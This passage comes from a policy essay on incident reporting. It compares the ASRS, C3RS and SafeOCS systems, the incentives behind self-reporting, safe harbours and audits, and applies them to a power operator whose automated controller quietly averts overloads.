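Suppose the fine is $500,000 and inspectors discover one violation in ten. A company that stays silent then pays $50,000 on average, so it loses nothing by reporting if the fine for doing so is $50,000. With 100 violators, this discount lets the authorities learn of all 100 violations instead of 10 and still collect $5 million. Violators pay as much on average as before, so the discount doesn't encourage violations.

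Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authorities don't have to spend money detecting people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. But inspectors must keep looking for people who don't report, because if the probability of detection, *p*, falls, the expected penalty for staying silent drops below the penalty for reporting.

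On the hot evening, the operator broke no law and would probably never have been found out. Both *s* and *p* are close to zero, so silence costs almost nothing. A promise of leniency is worth little to a company that has done nothing wrong, and reporting still has a cost. Suppose a report takes $2,000 of staff time and has a 1% chance of leading to a lawsuit or an early upgrade that costs $5 million. Its expected cost is then $52,000.

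A legal duty to report would make silence itself a violation. If the fine for silence were $200,000, the operator would save money by reporting only if the chance of discovery were at least 26%. The law could instead reduce the cost of reporting through a *safe harbour*, a legal promise that a report will not be used, or not fully used, to punish whoever made it. If that cost fell to $10,000, a 5% chance of discovery would be enough to make reporting worthwhile. The regulator could also raise the fine, but Takáts's model of bank reports showed that very high fines can lead companies to report everything.

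Even without a routine inspection, a later blackout could lead to discovery, because investigators would read the old logs. In a city that expects one blackout every 25 years, the chance that one occurs while the log of the hot evening still exists is about 2% if the operator keeps logs for six months and 8% if it keeps them for two years.

The model also assumes that companies know what they have done. An operator that never reads the controller's log doesn't know what it should report, and a fine for not reporting could give it a reason not to read the log. Wei and Heim also cite research supporting Hoefer's worry that firms write less down for fear of lawsuits. A duty to report therefore needs a separate duty to keep and review the log.

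### Three systems that protect the reporter

The United States has tried several ways to make reporting less risky. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and its railway counterpart, C3RS, protect individuals, while SafeOCS protects companies that drill for oil and gas offshore.

| | ASRS | C3RS | SafeOCS, well equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | People who work in or use aviation | Railroad workers | Operators |
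| Is it compulsory? | No | No | Yes |
| Recipient | NASA | NASA | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
| Main protection | No fine or licence suspension, with exceptions | No fine, licence suspension or discipline by the employer, with exceptions | The bureau keeps identifiable data from the regulator and the public |
| Reports a year | About 126,000 (2025 estimate) | About 4,000 (2025 estimate) | 337 (2023) |

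ASRS grew out of a crash that a shared warning about an earlier near miss could have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

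The FAA funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System but asked NASA to run it. In a policy document that NASA quotes, the FAA reasoned that more people would report if another agency received the raw data and kept their names secret. NASA analysts remove identifying details before adding a report to the public database. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

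ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, puts processing costs at about $3 million a year, or $24 per report. About 85% of the reports reach ASRS through airlines' internal systems, so much of the volume depends on company programmes as well as NASA's independence.

The evidence that ASRS prevents accidents is mostly indirect. NASA says ASRS contributed to a 1981 rule against distracting the crew during critical phases of flight, and to training that teaches crews to work as a team, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The system's long record does show that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers when they trust the recipient.

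The railway version has been much less successful. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of some 800 US railroads had joined, and that some later left because they thought it ineffective. Its processing contract costs about as much as the one for ASRS and comes to $750 per report. One likely reason for the low participation is that the protection depends on an agreement between the railroad and its regulator, so workers can use the system only if their employer has signed up. Pilots can use ASRS without their airline's approval.

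ASRS also depends on someone noticing an event. The captain who reported the fuel leak had seen the turned control wheel, but nobody saw the controller reroute the power. An engineer who found the rerouting in the log the next day could report it to a similar system, and might need protection from an employer that wanted to keep it secret. But protecting the engineer would not reduce the operator's fear of a lawsuit or an expensive new line.

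### Compulsory reports to a statistical agency

SafeOCS addresses that fear more directly. Offshore oil and gas operators must report failures of *blowout preventers* (large valve assemblies that can seal a well) and related equipment to a statistical agency, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. SafeOCS's *Latest Updates* (2026) explains that the law protects identifiable data sent to the agency from release to the public and other government bodies, including under freedom-of-information requests. Even the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates the operators, can't get the data from the agency. An official who wilfully discloses it can go to prison for up to five years. Under a 2023 rule, however, operators must also send failure data to BSEE themselves.

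Operators reported 5,562 failures of well control equipment from 2017 to 2023, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023). Crews found about 86% of them during maintenance, inspection or testing, and only two failures released more than a barrel of fluid from a well. SafeOCS, the program that collects these reports, therefore receives mostly precursors to accidents. A duty to report failures that an AI system silently averted would also collect mostly precursors.

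The 337 failures in 2023 were the fewest in any of the seven years. The rate was 20.6 per thousand days of operation, compared with 48.9 over the whole period. The bureau interprets this as an improvement, but only nine of the 22 active operators reported anything in 2023. Two operators with similar amounts of activity reported very different numbers over the seven years, and the bureau lists under-reporting as one possible explanation.

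The bureau can partly check for missing reports, because operators also send BSEE weekly reports on their wells. It compared the two sets of records for 2019 to 2023 and found 51 unreported cases in which a crew unexpectedly had to remove a blowout preventer from a well. That is a third of the 153 such cases counted since 2017. So even with a legal duty to report and strong confidentiality, operators left out many costly events.

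Some of this may not have been concealment. Most of the 51 cases involved blowout preventers above the water, which the drilling crew and the rig's mechanic typically look after alongside their other work. Rigs with underwater equipment have engineers dedicated to it. A power company could similarly fail to report because it has assigned nobody to review the controller's log.

Whether BSEE should receive its own copy is disputed. The Interior Department introduced that requirement in the 2023 rule, which made the statistical agency's confidentiality much less valuable to operators. Industry groups including NOIA (2022) had objected in advance, citing the legal protection that SafeOCS offered. In February, BSEE proposed dropping the duplicate reports, arguing that it would still have access to the results and trends (Federal Register, 2026). It estimated that the whole package of changes would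 save the industry $434,412 over ten years, or about $43,000 a year, which is too little for paperwork to be the main issue. Confidentiality may bring in franker reports, but inspectors can't use trends alone to decide which rig to visit.

### What nine industries suggest

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine US fields: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine won't volunteer information. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, which mostly cover serious harm. Agencies that can't punish anyone tend to run the systems meant for learning, and near-miss reporting is usually voluntary. SafeOCS is unusual because it requires reports but uses them mainly for learning.

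Some of the best evidence for compulsory reporting comes from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to notify state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. A duty to report averted blackouts could have similar loopholes, for instance if it exempted "routine" switching without defining the term.

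Voluntary reporting can work well when nobody expects blame. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's mostly voluntary system captures 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. It works less well when the worst performers can opt out. According to *offshore industry performance*, from Bud's Offshore Energy, members of an industry group that shares safety data accounted for 78% of offshore activity in 2024, but Cox, the company with by far the most violations that year, was not a member. An absence like that may matter more than the group's high coverage to a regulator looking for dangerous operators.

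The comparison is better evidence on how to design a reporting system than on whether to have one, because Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting and did not compare costs with benefits. They doubt that ASRS would suit AI developers, partly because competition discourages developers from sharing information and few of their staff belong to unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programmes. Those doubts apply less to power networks, which are often regional monopolies with unionised staff.

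Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argues for combining three kinds of AI incident report. Organisations would have to report specified incidents, anyone could voluntarily report others, and members of the public and journalists would have their own channel. CSET found that each kind has limitations when used alone. In healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared.

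Reports from the public would add little about silently averted failures, but voluntary reports could include what a compulsory count leaves out, such as an engineer's suspicion that a temperature sensor reads too low. CSET also recommends exploring automated data collection, which could work well here. If the controller sent its logged counts directly to the regulator, the operator wouldn't have to decide each time whether to report, though it would still control the settings that determine what counts as an event.

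### Lawsuits and uninformative reports

Opponents of a compulsory system argue that companies will write reports with their lawyers in mind, so the regulator will learn little. Of 119 relief valve failures reported to SafeOCS, 108 came with no further investigation or analysis, which gives this argument some support. But the valves are cheap and operators replaced nearly all of them, so there was often little reason to investigate.

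Short reports can still be useful when there are many of them. Pressure regulators, which keep hydraulic fluid at the right pressure, make up less than 3% of the components in a typical underwater system but accounted for 11.4% of the failures. Manufacturers can learn from that comparison without a candid, detailed account of each failure. A count of averted overloads would likewise be useful even if the operator's lawyers had vetted every report.

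The fear of lawsuits is harder to dismiss. In a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court. Doctors might not act as they said they would, but the incentive is clear. Medical privilege offers a compromise by protecting the report to the safety body but not the ordinary patient record. For a power network, the law could protect only the operator's analysis of what went wrong and what might fix it, and leave the switching log and sensor readings available to someone who sues after a blackout.

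A safe harbour for operators should also exclude falsified logs and deliberate violations, and an operator that reported the same overloaded line for five years should still have to answer for not fixing it. That last exception gives the operator a reason to repair the line, but it also leaves some legal risk in reporting, which is why the cost in the example was $10,000, not just the $2,000 of staff time. GovAI's proposed trial of safe harbours for AI developers could help show how much protection is enough.

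### Keeping the public informed

Confidential systems can publish a lot. SafeOCS updates its public dashboards monthly, and in January it released a study of underground safety valves based on failures from 2017 to 2024. Engineers can use this information to choose and maintain equipment. But the SafeOCS annual report identifies operators by number, so people who live near a badly run operation can't tell which company is responsible.

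Anonymous figures would be even less useful to residents of the city with the weak line, who could not learn anything about their own network from a national total. Anonymity is also hard to maintain when there are few companies, since someone who knows the industry may recognise the largest operator from its level of activity.

Delayed publication is a partial solution. A regulator could wait a year before publishing each operator's counts by name, which would still be soon enough to reveal a network that deteriorates over several years. Because of the risk of attack, it could withhold the location of a weak line until the operator repairs it. It should also set a final date for publishing the location, so that the operator can't keep it secret by postponing the repair.

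The public would also need some assurance that the counts are complete. As the statistical agency does offshore, an auditor could look for unreported events in a second set of records, such as logs from switches and relays that the controller can't alter. Suppose the controller averts 40 overloads a year and the auditor checks eight of them at random, so that each hidden event has a 20% chance of discovery. With the $200,000 fine, hiding an event would cost the operator $40,000 on average. Reporting it would cost $10,000 with a safe harbour and $52,000 without one, so this audit would make reporting cheaper than hiding only if the safe harbour existed.

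If an operator hid ten of the 40 events, the audit would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of them. The audit could also provide a rough estimate of how many events went unreported. If the operator reported 30 overloads and the auditor found six of the eight sampled events among them, the operator probably reported about three quarters of the total, which would then be around 40. Eight events are too few for a precise estimate, but several years of audits would improve it. The regulator could publish each operator's result by name without delay, because the share of events an operator reports doesn't show where its network is weak.
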